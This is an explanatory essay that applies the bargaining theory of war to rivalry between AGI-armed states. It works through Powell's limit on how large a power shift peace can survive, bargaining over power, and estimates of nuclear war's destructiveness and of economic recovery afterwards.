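# How destructive war between AGI-armed states would be, and how large a shift in power peace could survive

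## How a shift in power can lead to a war both sides would rather avoid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), notes that most definitions also require some autonomy. An AGI-armed state is one that can use such systems for industry, research and war. Several states may become AGI-armed at about the same time and may then agree to hold back, for instance by slowing the development of stronger systems or by leaving certain weapons unbuilt. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint among the great powers instead of threats to attack one another over AI. But over the decades that an agreement is meant to last, one member will find better algorithms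 or build power stations faster than the others, and its chance of winning a war will grow. How unequally can the members grow before one of them prefers war to the agreement?

Political scientists usually approach questions of this kind through the bargaining theory of war, which explains every war as a failed negotiation. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this theory displaced an older view in the standard textbooks, that states fought because they wanted something and thought victory was worth the losses.

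### War as a failed bargain

War destroys things that one side or the other could have kept, so a dispute over territory is not enough to explain why two states fight. Even a victor who considers the war worthwhile would have done better to get the same result without fighting, and both sides know this before the war starts. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is why they did not settle beforehand.

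Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war permanently destroys a tenth of the territory's value, leaving 90. Each state can expect an average of 45 from fighting, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. These minimum demands add up to 90, and the states have 100 to divide, so every split from 45–55 to 55–45 suits both at least as well as war. The 10 that war would have destroyed is the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides save by not fighting.

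Deals that both states prefer to war exist even when the odds are uneven. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 from war and its opponent 18, which together is still 10 less than the prize. Relative power changes which deals both would accept, but it does not eliminate them. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a state certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the victor.

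Fearon's argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. The second assumption looks doubtful when the dispute is over a throne or a holy place. Fearon replied that states can compensate one another with money or with concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that two states could also avoid the destruction of war by holding a lottery for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as the war. But nobody could make the loser of the lottery hand the prize over. This lack of anyone to enforce a promise is also what makes a shift in power dangerous.

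### When power is moving

Suppose now that the territory yields an income of 100 every year. The winner of a war would collect the income for good, less the tenth that the war destroys. If they fight this year, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. From next year on, one state (the rising state) will have a 70 percent chance of winning, and the other (the declining state) only 30 percent. Both states know all of this.

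If the declining state fights now, it can expect 45 a year. If it waits, its rival could expect 63 a year from war (70 percent of 90) and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the declining state at most 37 a year. The rising state can try to compensate it in advance, but can give away no more than the whole 100 this year. The best peace on offer therefore gives the declining state 100 this year and 37 in every later year. Over eight years, war yields slightly more than this, 360 to 359, and the gap widens from then on, so on these numbers a declining state that looks further ahead does better to attack at once.

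Yet an even split every year would have given each of them 50, more than the 45 either can expect from fighting now. The rising state would agree to that split today, but next year it could get 63 by force, so 50 will no longer satisfy it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain better than war exists, but one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to. Slantchev stresses that sincerity does not help. Even if the rising state means its promise, whether it keeps it will depend on its incentive at the time, and no authority above states can compel it.

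Peace can survive a smaller shift more easily. If the rising state's chance of winning goes only from 50 to 55 percent, it can expect 49.5 from a later war, which leaves up to 50.5 for the declining state, more than the 45 it can expect from fighting now. At 60 percent the most the declining state can hope for is 46, which is barely enough. These figures assume that the rising state lets its rival have the whole bargaining surplus. If it instead drove the hardest possible bargain after the five-point shift, it could push the declining state down to 40.5, and a patient rival that foresaw this would again have reason to fight. A small shift therefore makes a lasting peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, while a large shift can rule it out however much the rising state is willing to concede. Slantchev notes that states can absorb a shift more easily if it arrives in small steps, with a chance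 to renegotiate after each.

In this example nobody expects the rising state to attack. The usual account of preventive war is that the declining state fears a later attack, but Fearon argued that it fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His illustration is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the consequences of Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia might never have invaded anyone, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders thought such pressure might break up Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise to refrain would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon did not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped, early in the crisis, that Russia would give way, and the preventive motive made them more willing to risk that it would not.

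One partial remedy in the theory is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength, which it may prefer to being attacked while it is still weak. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The remedy works only if states can reliably transfer whatever makes them strong, which seems easier with territory than with a lead in research.

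Thucydides wrote that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athenian power. Fearon argued in 1995 that growth alone doesn't explain war, since the two sides could in principle bargain over its consequences. He attributed war to their inability to make binding promises. Powell developed this point over the following decade, beginning with a 1999 book, *In the Shadow of Power*, on how states cope with a rising rival. His 2004 article traced the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics, where a group that is strong today cannot rely on receiving concessions once it is weak. His 2006 article extended the explanation to a kind of war that theorists had treated as a separate case.

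### Prevention, pre-emption and misjudgement

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later and wants to avoid bargaining or fighting from that position. Its rival need not be planning an attack. A state starts a pre-emptive war during a crisis, because it believes that an attack on it is imminent and sees an advantage in striking first.

If whoever strikes first in the original example has a 60 percent chance of winning, each state can expect 54 from a surprise attack. Removing the temptation for both would take at least 108, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell showed that a first-strike advantage is also a shift in power. A state that keeps talking when it could have struck gives its opponent the chance to strike first,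 and so becomes weaker within hours instead of years.

Fearon doubted that pre-emption alone had started many wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of striking first, had been living at peace with the same weapons. A first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes every other difficulty harder to settle.

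Two terms from nuclear strategy recur in the debate on AI and war. A disarming strike is an attack that destroys an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A government might order one in a crisis because the other side seems about to launch, or in calm times because the other side's weapons will be harder to find in five years. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive a disarming strike and could still destroy the attacker's cities. According to Slantchev, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could count on having such a force between 1949 and the mid-1960s, and nuclear submarines made survival feasible.

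Writers on AI do not always keep the two motives apart. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and warns of "pre-emptive war" to stop a rival from reaching it. Such a war would usually be called preventive, because the rival is building something, not preparing to attack. The post describes the commitment problem in its most extreme form. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, could ignore any promise it had made on the way there. The post puts the chance that a state developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than half, though this is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced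 Artificial Intelligence*, consider two temptations for a state to go to war: to deny AGI to a rival and to secure AGI's advantages for itself.

War can also come from misjudgement. If each state believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, regardless of who strikes first, each will again demand 54 and they will again find no deal, but this time at least one of them is wrong about its chances. Sharing information honestly would help, but states have reasons to bluff and to conceal. Before the war of 1904, the Japanese government knew far more than the Russian government about how the two armies compared. It could not simply announce that its troops were good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

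AI may make such errors more likely. According to the LessWrong post, satellites can help estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres but reveal little about the algorithms running inside. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. Better information would reduce that danger, but it would not help the declining state in the example above, which had reason to attack even though it knew all the numbers.

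### Where AI enters the comparison

AI could alter the size of the shift in power, the cost of war, or the value of what the states are fighting over.

Of these, the shift attracts the most attention. If AGI speeds up industry and weapons research, a state that pulls ahead might raise its chance of winning by tens of percentage points in a few years. Shifts that large have been hard to find in the past. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, conceded that the theory seems to need a very large shift and that this may look suspect, since a state can usually offset some of a rival's gains by spending more on arms. A lead in AI would be more dangerous if extra spending could not close it.

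The more war destroys, the larger the shift in power that peace can survive. If war destroyed half of the prize instead of a tenth, the declining state could expect only 25 a year from fighting now, and a settlement could still leave it as much as 65 after the rising state's chance of winning reached 70 percent. If war destroyed only a hundredth, fighting now would be worth 49.5 a year. A shift from 50 to 55 percent, which left room for peace when war destroyed a tenth, would then give the declining state a reason to attack, because a later settlement could leave it at most 45.55. AI could make war more or less destructive, depending among other things on whether it leaves second-strike forces intact.

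The same fraction also depends on the value of the stakes. Fearon's model measures the damage from war relative to what the states could gain by winning, so the share destroyed can fall even if the war kills just as many people. If control of AGI brought control of future economic growth, and the prize rose from 100 to 1,000 while the damage stayed at 10, the share destroyed would fall from a tenth to a hundredth. That assumes the war would spare the new part of the prize. But war can also destroy data centres and chip factories, and if it destroyed a tenth of the new part as well as a tenth of the old, the share destroyed would still be a tenth.

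## How large a power shift the cost of war can offset

In the example above, where war destroyed a tenth of the prize, peace could survive a shift of ten percentage points but not one of twenty. The exact limit for any level of destruction follows from a condition in Powell's 2006 article.

### Powell's condition

Suppose the disputed territory yields an income of 1 every year. The rising state would win a war with probability p today and p + Δ from next year on, where Δ is the power shift. War permanently destroys a share d of the income. Both states value next year's income at δ times the same income today. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient state. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 1/(1−δ) today, or 50 when δ is 0.98.

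If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1−p and collects whatever the war has left. It can expect

(1−p)(1−d) / (1−δ).

If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole income. From next year on the rising state could get (p+Δ)(1−d) a year by fighting and will accept no less. At best, then, peace is worth

1 + δ[1 − (p+Δ)(1−d)] / (1−δ)

to the declining state. It attacks if the value of war is greater than the value of this peace. Multiplying both by 1−δ and collecting terms turns that comparison into

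δΔ − (1−δ)p > d/(1−d).

For very patient states δ is almost 1, the term with p vanishes, and what remains is Powell's result:

Δ(1−d) > d.

If the declining state waits, its chance of winning a war falls by Δ. Since war would destroy a share d of the prize, waiting reduces what the declining state can expect to win by Δ(1−d). Peace saves the two states d in total. If Δ(1−d) is greater than d, the rising state cannot fully compensate the declining state for waiting. The largest tolerable shift is therefore d/(1−d).

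| Share of the prize that war destroys | Tolerable shift | How far the rising state's chance of winning can climb from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | to 51% |
| 5% | 0.05 | to 55% |
| 10% | 0.11 | to 61% |
| 20% | 0.25 | to 75% |
| 33% | 0.5 | to 100% |
| 50% | 1 | to 100% |

If two patient states are evenly matched, the rising state's chance of winning can grow by at most 50 percentage points, to certain victory. A war that destroys a third of the prize therefore rules out preventive war between them, at least if the rising state is willing to concede enough. A rising state that starts with only a 20 percent chance could gain 80 points, and war would have to destroy about 44 percent of the prize to offset that. A war that destroys half the prize offsets any possible shift, whatever the starting odds.

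So it matters a great deal where on this scale a war between AGI-armed states would fall. If AI reduced the destruction from 80 percent of the prize to 50, the declining state would still have no reason to attack. A reduction from 10 percent to 1 would cut the shift that peace could survive from eleven percentage points to one. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concerns the largest possible shift, in which one state gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the two states started as equals, the other state could be deterred only if it expected war to destroy at least a third of the prize.

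The same limit applies to the temptation to strike first. Fearon compared a state's chance of winning if it attacks first with its chance if it is attacked. If the gap exceeds both sides' combined losses from war, as a share of the prize's value, no peaceful division is self-enforcing. In Powell's notation, the gap must stay below d/(1−d). The surprise attack described earlier raised the attacker's chance from 40 to 60 percent, a gap of 20 points, but a war that destroyed a tenth could offset only 11. Fearon added that an advantage that only makes the attacker's losses smaller than the defender's doesn't create this problem, though it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

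### Whose costs count

A war may also impose costs that a country pays once, such as the money spent on fighting or factories that it can rebuild. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. Let c_D be what a war now would cost the declining state, and c_R what a war later would cost the rising state, both in years of the disputed income. The same steps as before lead to war when

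δp₂ − p₁ > (1−δ)(c_D + δc_R).

Powell's article gives this inequality in full, then repeats it without the rising state's cost. The slip does not affect his conclusion, which concerns extremely patient states, but the missing term matters here because the rising state's cost of a future war protects the declining state. A rival that would suffer heavy damage in that war will settle for less.

If the odds are even today, δ is 0.98, and a war would cost each side two and a half years of the disputed income, peace can survive a shift of about 11 points. If both governments then learn that the rising state will soon have weapons that let it fight at almost no cost to itself, the tolerable shift falls to about 6 points. Peace becomes less secure before anyone has built the weapons, even though a war today would cost just as much as before.

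One-off costs also count for less when states care more about the distant future, because the prize is worth more years of income. With δ at 0.99 instead of 0.98, the 11 points in this example fall to between 5 and 6. So whether a country could recover matters as much as how much damage the war does.

Both conditions, like the earlier examples, leave the whole bargaining surplus to the declining state. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a harsher kind of bargaining, in which one state makes every demand and the other can only accept or fight. A rising state that makes the demands will later keep the whole surplus for itself. Even if it gives up the entire income in the year before the shift, Fearon's algebra then leads to war when

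δp₂ − p₁ > (1−δ)²c_D.

The rising state's cost of war no longer matters, because the declining state no longer gains anything from it. The declining state's own cost hardly matters either, since waiting only delays it by a year. With the numbers above, the tolerable shift is about one point instead of eleven.

Most real bargaining presumably falls between these extremes. A patient declining state that expects a share s of what peace saves can tolerate a shift of s × d/(1−d), so an even split halves every figure in the table. Powell makes a similar point in his appendix, where the state with more bargaining power can tolerate a larger shift against it.

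### When slow shifts add up

In the formulas so far, the whole shift arrives in a single year. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) write in *The Armed Peace* that if the two states can renegotiate while power is shifting, the rising state will extract one small concession after another and there will be no war.

This comes from Fearon's 1996 model, in which power shifts only because one state gives up territory. The state asked to yield compares each small concession with war. As long as a little more territory brings only a little more military strength, the rising state can always find a demand that its rival would rather accept than go to war. But where extra territory greatly improves the odds of winning a war, the smaller state may keep conceding until it has virtually disappeared.

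A lead in technology is different because it can keep growing even if the declining state refuses to make concessions. The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that slow shifts of this kind can together cause war, even if no single year's change would be large enough to do so.

Suppose two states contest a territory that yields an income of 100 a year. Both have a discount factor of 0.98, so all future income is worth 5,000 today. War destroys a tenth of the income. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now, and its chance climbs steadily to 70 percent. If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 54 a year, worth 2,700 today. In the best peace it can hope for, its rival hands over the entire income until the shift is complete and leaves it 37 a year afterwards.

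| Years until the shift is complete | Value of the best peace to the declining state | Value of war now | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,913 | 2,700 | War |
| 5 | 2,153 | 2,700 | War |
| 10 | 2,426 | 2,700 | War |
| 15 | 2,674 | 2,700 | War |
| 20 | 2,897 | 2,700 | Peace |

In the fifteen-year case the rising state gains only two points a year, far below the 11 that a war this destructive can offset. A government that checked each year's change against the table of tolerable shifts would see no danger. But the declining state compares war today with everything that will follow, including what its rival will be able to demand in year fifteen. In symbols, peace cannot last when

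δᵀp₂ − p₁ > d/(1−d),

where T is the number of years until the rising state's chance reaches p₂.

Spreading a shift over more years helps preserve peace because the rising state can compensate the declining state for longer, and because the declining state gives less weight to distant losses. How much it helps depends heavily on how patient governments are. If they discount the future by 5 percent a year instead of 2, the same 30-point shift is dangerous only if it takes about six years or less. At 1 percent, even a shift spread over 31 years leads to war. If a state cares equally about all future years, the danger depends on the total size of the shift, not its speed.

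Faster technical change would reduce this protection. Starting from the same 40 percent, peace can survive a shift of about 37 points over twenty years, but only 14 points over three. If AI compressed two decades of relative growth into three years, a shift that peace could have survived might instead lead to an attack. This assumes that one side gains faster than the other. If both states' weapons improve equally quickly, even large improvements may not change either side's odds of winning.

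Even the twenty-year figure is optimistic, because the rising state would have to give up the whole disputed income for two decades while its chance of winning a war grew every year. It could rationally accept this for the sake of its later position, but few governments could defend such terms at home. With smaller concessions, the shift would have to be even smaller or slower for peace to survive.

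### The cost of staying armed

Peace has costs of its own. States that do not fight must still pay for the forces that deter an attack, and the winner of a war might no longer need them. Suppose this spending takes a share g of the disputed income every year. After the shift, the declining state can get at most 1 − g − (p+Δ)(1−d) a year, while attacking now is still worth (1−p)(1−d). For patient states the tolerable shift then falls to

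(d−g) / (1−d).

If war destroys a tenth and arms take 2 percent, the largest power shift that peace can survive is about 9 points, instead of 11 without the arms spending. If AI halved the destruction to 5 percent and an arms race doubled the spending to 4 percent, the limit would fall to about 1 point.

If g is greater than d, the formula gives a negative number, and at least one state would prefer war even if the balance of power never changed. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. In his model, each state chooses how much of its resources to spend on arms. At least one of two very patient states prefers to attack if the destruction from war is smaller than their combined military spending plus a further term for what a state risks by letting its rival be the one to arm fully for an attack. War then happens because deterring the rival forever costs more than one attempt to eliminate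 it, not because power suddenly changes.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be permanently ready to inflict greater losses than it suffered. He feared that if the expense continued indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower seems to have expected deterrence to work, Powell points out, but he worried that the country could not afford it forever.

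The adjustment for arms is easy to overstate when there are several AGI-armed states. Defeating one still leaves the others to deter, so g should include only the weapons that defeating that one would make unnecessary. Apart from any effect on trust, an agreement to limit arms also increases the shift in power that peace can survive, because it makes peace less expensive. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, lowering arms spending from 5 percent of the income to 1 percent raises the limit from about 6 points to 10.

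### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume two states that agree about each side's odds of winning, the damage war would do and the coming shift in power. They can divide the income however they like, but cannot borrow against future income to pay larger compensation now. War can happen only once, and the winner takes everything that survives. Neither state is risk-averse.

Some of these assumptions probably make peace look harder than it is. A government that dreads total defeat will accept a worse settlement to avoid the gamble of war. Fearon noted in 1995 that if a new military technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

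Treating each state as a single decision-maker can understate the risk of war. In another of Powell's models, the odds between two states never change, but the faction governing one of them expects a victorious war to help it stay in power. Suppose this faction has a 50 percent chance of keeping office in peacetime and an 80 percent chance after a victory, and that whoever is out of office gets a fifth of the country's resources. If the two states are evenly matched, the faction prefers war to any settlement the other state would offer as long as war destroys less than about 15 percent of what is at stake. If each state were a single decision-maker, destruction of a tenth would be enough to prevent war, because there is no shift in power to offset. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether governments weigh these things as the theory expects.

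### Bargaining over the shift itself

A more basic objection is that the formulas take the shift as given. The rising state could reduce the shift by giving up some of its new strength, as mentioned earlier. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why states do not always do this.

Chadefaux adds this option to a two-period bargaining model. The states divide a territory, which they value, and a stock of military resources, which they value only as a means of winning wars. In this model they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift would otherwise have been, because the rising state hands over enough resources in the first period to keep its later demands within what its rival will accept.

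States have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. By the early 1920s the United States was building a fleet that Britain would have struggled to match, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed instead to limits that meant destroying 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, went further by covering the industries behind military power. France and Germany placed their coal and steel under a common authority, so that German industry could grow without causing an uncontrolled shift in power against France. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases are invisible, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never start building.

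Some of these bargains harmed states that were not party to them. Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, which saw the balance of power moving against it, and part of the remedy was to give Austria a piece of Poland.

Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which this option fails, and some look likely to apply to AI. If the option always worked, no power shift could cause a war, and the limit d/(1−d) would matter little.

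Military strength sometimes can't be changed gradually. A state cannot acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, for example, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes vulnerable itself. Powell finds the same limit for concessions that abruptly change the odds. If the state making the concession also has the bargaining power, only a jump of more than d/(1−d) makes war certain, but if its opponent has the bargaining power, a jump of any size can.

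Knowledge is harder to hand over than territory, but Chadefaux considers this less serious than it sounds, because knowledge helps win wars mostly in combination with material resources, and a state can hand over or destroy enough of those to compensate. This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. A government cannot forget an algorithm, but it could limit the number of chips that run it. It could also share the algorithm, since software is easier to copy than an army's morale, although its rival would have to check that it had received the best version.

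The objection is weakest where the same asset provides both military power and income. In the model that always ends in peace, a rising state that gives up resources loses only bargaining strength. If the resources also make it rich, it has to sacrifice prosperity too, and it may decide that reassuring its rival is not worth it. Chadefaux's example is China, which might not be willing to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Data centres would make this problem acute if the same machines ran factories in peacetime and planned attacks in war. According to Chadefaux, agreement is hardest when the rising state is impatient and the declining state is patient, because the rising state refuses to sacrifice much now for later gains, while its rival cares a great deal about those later years.

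Other countries make a deal between two states harder to reach, because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the rest. Chadefaux shows with a three-state model that this loss can make the disarming state prefer war with the declining neighbour, even though the two could bargain over power. The model excludes alliances, so it shows only that the problem can arise. That possibility is still a problem for an agreement among several AGI-armed states, since a concession that satisfies one member may leave the state making it exposed to others.

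Domestic politics can also wreck a bargain. Many right-wing politicians and army officers in Japan regarded the London Naval Agreement of 1930, which followed the Washington treaty, as treason, and that year somebody tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. Even a popular agreement may not outlast the government that made it, and a declining state that expects the rising state's next leader to be more aggressive will give less weight to the current leader's offers.

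The best way to combine Chadefaux's argument with Powell's is to apply the limit to the part of the shift that the states cannot bargain away. If a 20-point shift is coming and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the rising state has to give up only about 9 points of its advance, and compensation can cover the other 11. If war would destroy only 1 percent, it has to give up 19. Arms agreements are therefore more necessary and more demanding when war would be less destructive.

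### How fighting can restore a deal

Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total military victory. It's not obvious how a war can end in a negotiated settlement if it started because a coming shift in power made peace impossible. They argue that fighting makes a settlement possible by using up the resources that made an attack attractive.

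In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the states can negotiate before each one. Every battle destroys some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse, in which case the other takes whatever is left. A state that attacks while its opponent is keeping the peace runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so any settlement must deter surprise attacks. While there is much to win, the threat of a long war may not be enough to deter them. As the fighting destroys resources, a surprise attack gains less, and eventually a weaker threat is enough.

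In one of their examples, each side starts with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18 percent chance that one side or the other will collapse. The two sides fight twelve battles and then make peace if neither has collapsed, and both know from the start that the war will go this way. By the time they make peace, they have destroyed 24 units, twice the value of the prize, and each would have been better off conceding it at the start.

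The two sides could have stopped fighting after five battles if each had believed that the other would answer a surprise attack by fighting to the end. Neither believed it, because both expected to make peace after the twelfth battle at the latest. The expected punishment for breaking the peace was therefore too mild to deter either side.

The example proves that a limited war of this kind is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often one would occur. With an 18 percent chance of collapse in each battle, there is only about a 9 percent chance that both sides survive all twelve. Otherwise, the war would end in one side's total defeat.

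Leventoğlu and Slantchev model the advantage of surprise, though they expect their results to apply to other rapid shifts in power. If a shift comes from growth, fighting would have to destroy whatever was making the rising state stronger. A war that wrecked its data centres and power stations might do that, and the declining state could then accept a settlement it had rejected before the war. But if the rising state could rebuild within a few years, the shift would begin again.

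## The view that war between AGI-armed states will stay ruinous

Fighting can lead to a settlement only if both sides survive it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, whose 1995 article helped found the bargaining theory, doubts that any state could safely fight a major war against a nuclear-armed opponent, and he expects AGI to change this very little. He uses "AGI" broadly, for anything from current AI models to superintelligence, and argues that none of it would much improve a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. This holds as long as enough of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets, which Fearon expects and others dispute.

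### Why a stronger state still could not invade

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy them at any point in a war, even after its own army has lost. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, made this point in 1966, and Fearon thinks people miss it when they attribute what strategists call the nuclear revolution in international politics to the size of the explosions. An invader with a larger economy and better drones might therefore win every battle against a nuclear-armed state and still lose its own capital.

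North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and about 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but still has not been able to make North Korea stop developing its own.

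Nuclear weapons may not be what has protected North Korea. Nobody invaded it between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, and Fearon himself mentions that Seoul lies within easy reach of its conventional missiles. Still, a state can evidently fall very far behind its neighbours and survive, which is what a declining state most wants to know.

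Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where the stronger contestant may beat an opponent who cares more about winning, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go higher gets its way. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

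### More destruction and a smaller shift

Nuclear retaliation makes war more destructive, which raises d. It also makes conquest unlikely whichever side has the better army, which reduces the power shift, Δ.

Other factors can change d without changing Δ, or the reverse. If war would ruin both countries' trade, d would be higher, but Δ would stay the same because the stronger army would still win. Minefields that nobody could cross would reduce Δ because extra tanks would no longer help, but they wouldn't make war much more destructive.

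Suppose a lead in AI would raise one state's chance of winning a purely conventional war from 50 to 90 percent. A war would have to destroy about 29 percent of the prize to offset this shift. If nuclear weapons cut the influence of conventional strength to a tenth, the rising state's chance would climb only to 54 percent, and a war would have to destroy only 4 percent of the prize to offset the shift.

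The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and conventional strength probably has some influence. A state that loses the conventional battles must decide whether to escalate, which puts it in a weak bargaining position. A state's willingness to run risks can also change, and might rise if AGI gave it better shelters and defences.

Fearon also expects the conventional shift to arrive more slowly than talk of sudden "wonder weapons" implies. Turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into factories and trained units takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross ground that the other side can watch and hit more accurately than before. A government that cannot tell whether a rival has penetrated its networks will also trust its own plan of attack less. But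 he allows that a state would gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its rival's communications.

Even if nuclear war turned out to be less destructive than people fear, the small size of the shift in power could still keep the peace. But war's destructiveness and the small size of the shift both depend on the same nuclear weapons. An attacker able to destroy them before launch would both make war less destructive and make its conventional superiority decisive.

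### How many people a nuclear war would kill

At the low end, a simulated war between NATO and Russia, reported by Business Insider, killed 34.1 million people and injured 57.4 million in under five hours. Those deaths amount to about 3 percent of the combined population, not counting people who would later die from fallout or hunger.

Most of the deaths in the highest estimates come from famine. Burning cities would send black smoke into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years, and the resulting cold and drought would ruin harvests. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, put the famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia at about 6 billion. In smaller wars, famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people. The 6 billion figure assumes that international trade stops, that each country gives enough food for normal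 activity to as many people as it can, and that everyone else starves. If some trade continued and farmers adapted quickly, many of these people might live. But the estimate omits the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order.

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite published estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of direct deaths and 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food. In their own simulations, changes in ultraviolet radiation add very little to this toll. Damage to the ozone layer after a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. A war between the United States and Russia would slightly reduce skin cancer deaths, because the smoke would block so much sunlight. They did not estimate how the extra ultraviolet radiation would affect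 crops.

Scientists disagree mainly about the smoke. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee ran no simulations. It concluded that uncertainties about targets, fires, smoke and society accumulate at each step, and that nobody can yet give precise outcomes for any particular war. The largest war it considered plausible involved 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 assumed in the largest famine scenario. The 6 billion figure is therefore better read as a possible worst case than a forecast.

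### From ruin to a value for d

The value of d depends on how quickly the two countries could recover. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025) reviews decades of forecasts, almost all of them about the United States. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum estimated that American output could return to 80 percent of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. A 1982 Cato Institute report gave 40 or 50 years as more realistic, if recovery was possible at all. In 1987 researchers at MIT modelled a much smaller attack, with 240 weapons aimed at the energy industry, and found that most Americans would starve and the survivors would live at a "near-medieval" level for decades.

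The MIT researchers predicted the worse outcome from the smaller attack because they modelled how industries depend on one another. If refineries are destroyed, lorries run short of fuel and food does not reach the cities. Most of the optimistic studies also assumed that property rights, law enforcement and markets would keep working.

The table below gives rough values of d for these three forecasts, assuming a discount factor of 0.98 and equal damage to both countries. The initial falls in income are also assumptions, chosen to fit the forecasts.

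| What happens to income after the war | Share of all future income lost (d) | Tolerable shift |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 60%, recovers steadily over 13 to 14 years | 8% | 9 points |
| Falls by 80%, recovers steadily over 50 years | 30% | 43 points |
| Falls by 90% for 30 years, then recovers over 50 | 59% | Any |

If recovery is quick, d is far below the one-third needed to rule out preventive war between evenly matched states. Even if recovery takes fifty years, d is still just below one-third. Raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss in the middle row to about 17 percent.

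These percentages count the dead only as lost income. A government that also cares about its citizens' lives, or about its own survival, would put d much higher. If famine killed most of the population, d would exceed a third however quickly the survivors rebuilt. It would also be higher if the states were fighting over a single province, because the damage could then exceed the province's value.

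Losses from a large nuclear war could therefore plausibly range from about 8 percent to nearly everything. The low end is hard to believe because it requires most citizens to survive and their institutions to keep working after major cities are destroyed. A full-scale attack on both countries' cities would very probably cause losses above one-third, but a war in which each side used a few dozen warheads, mostly away from cities, might not.

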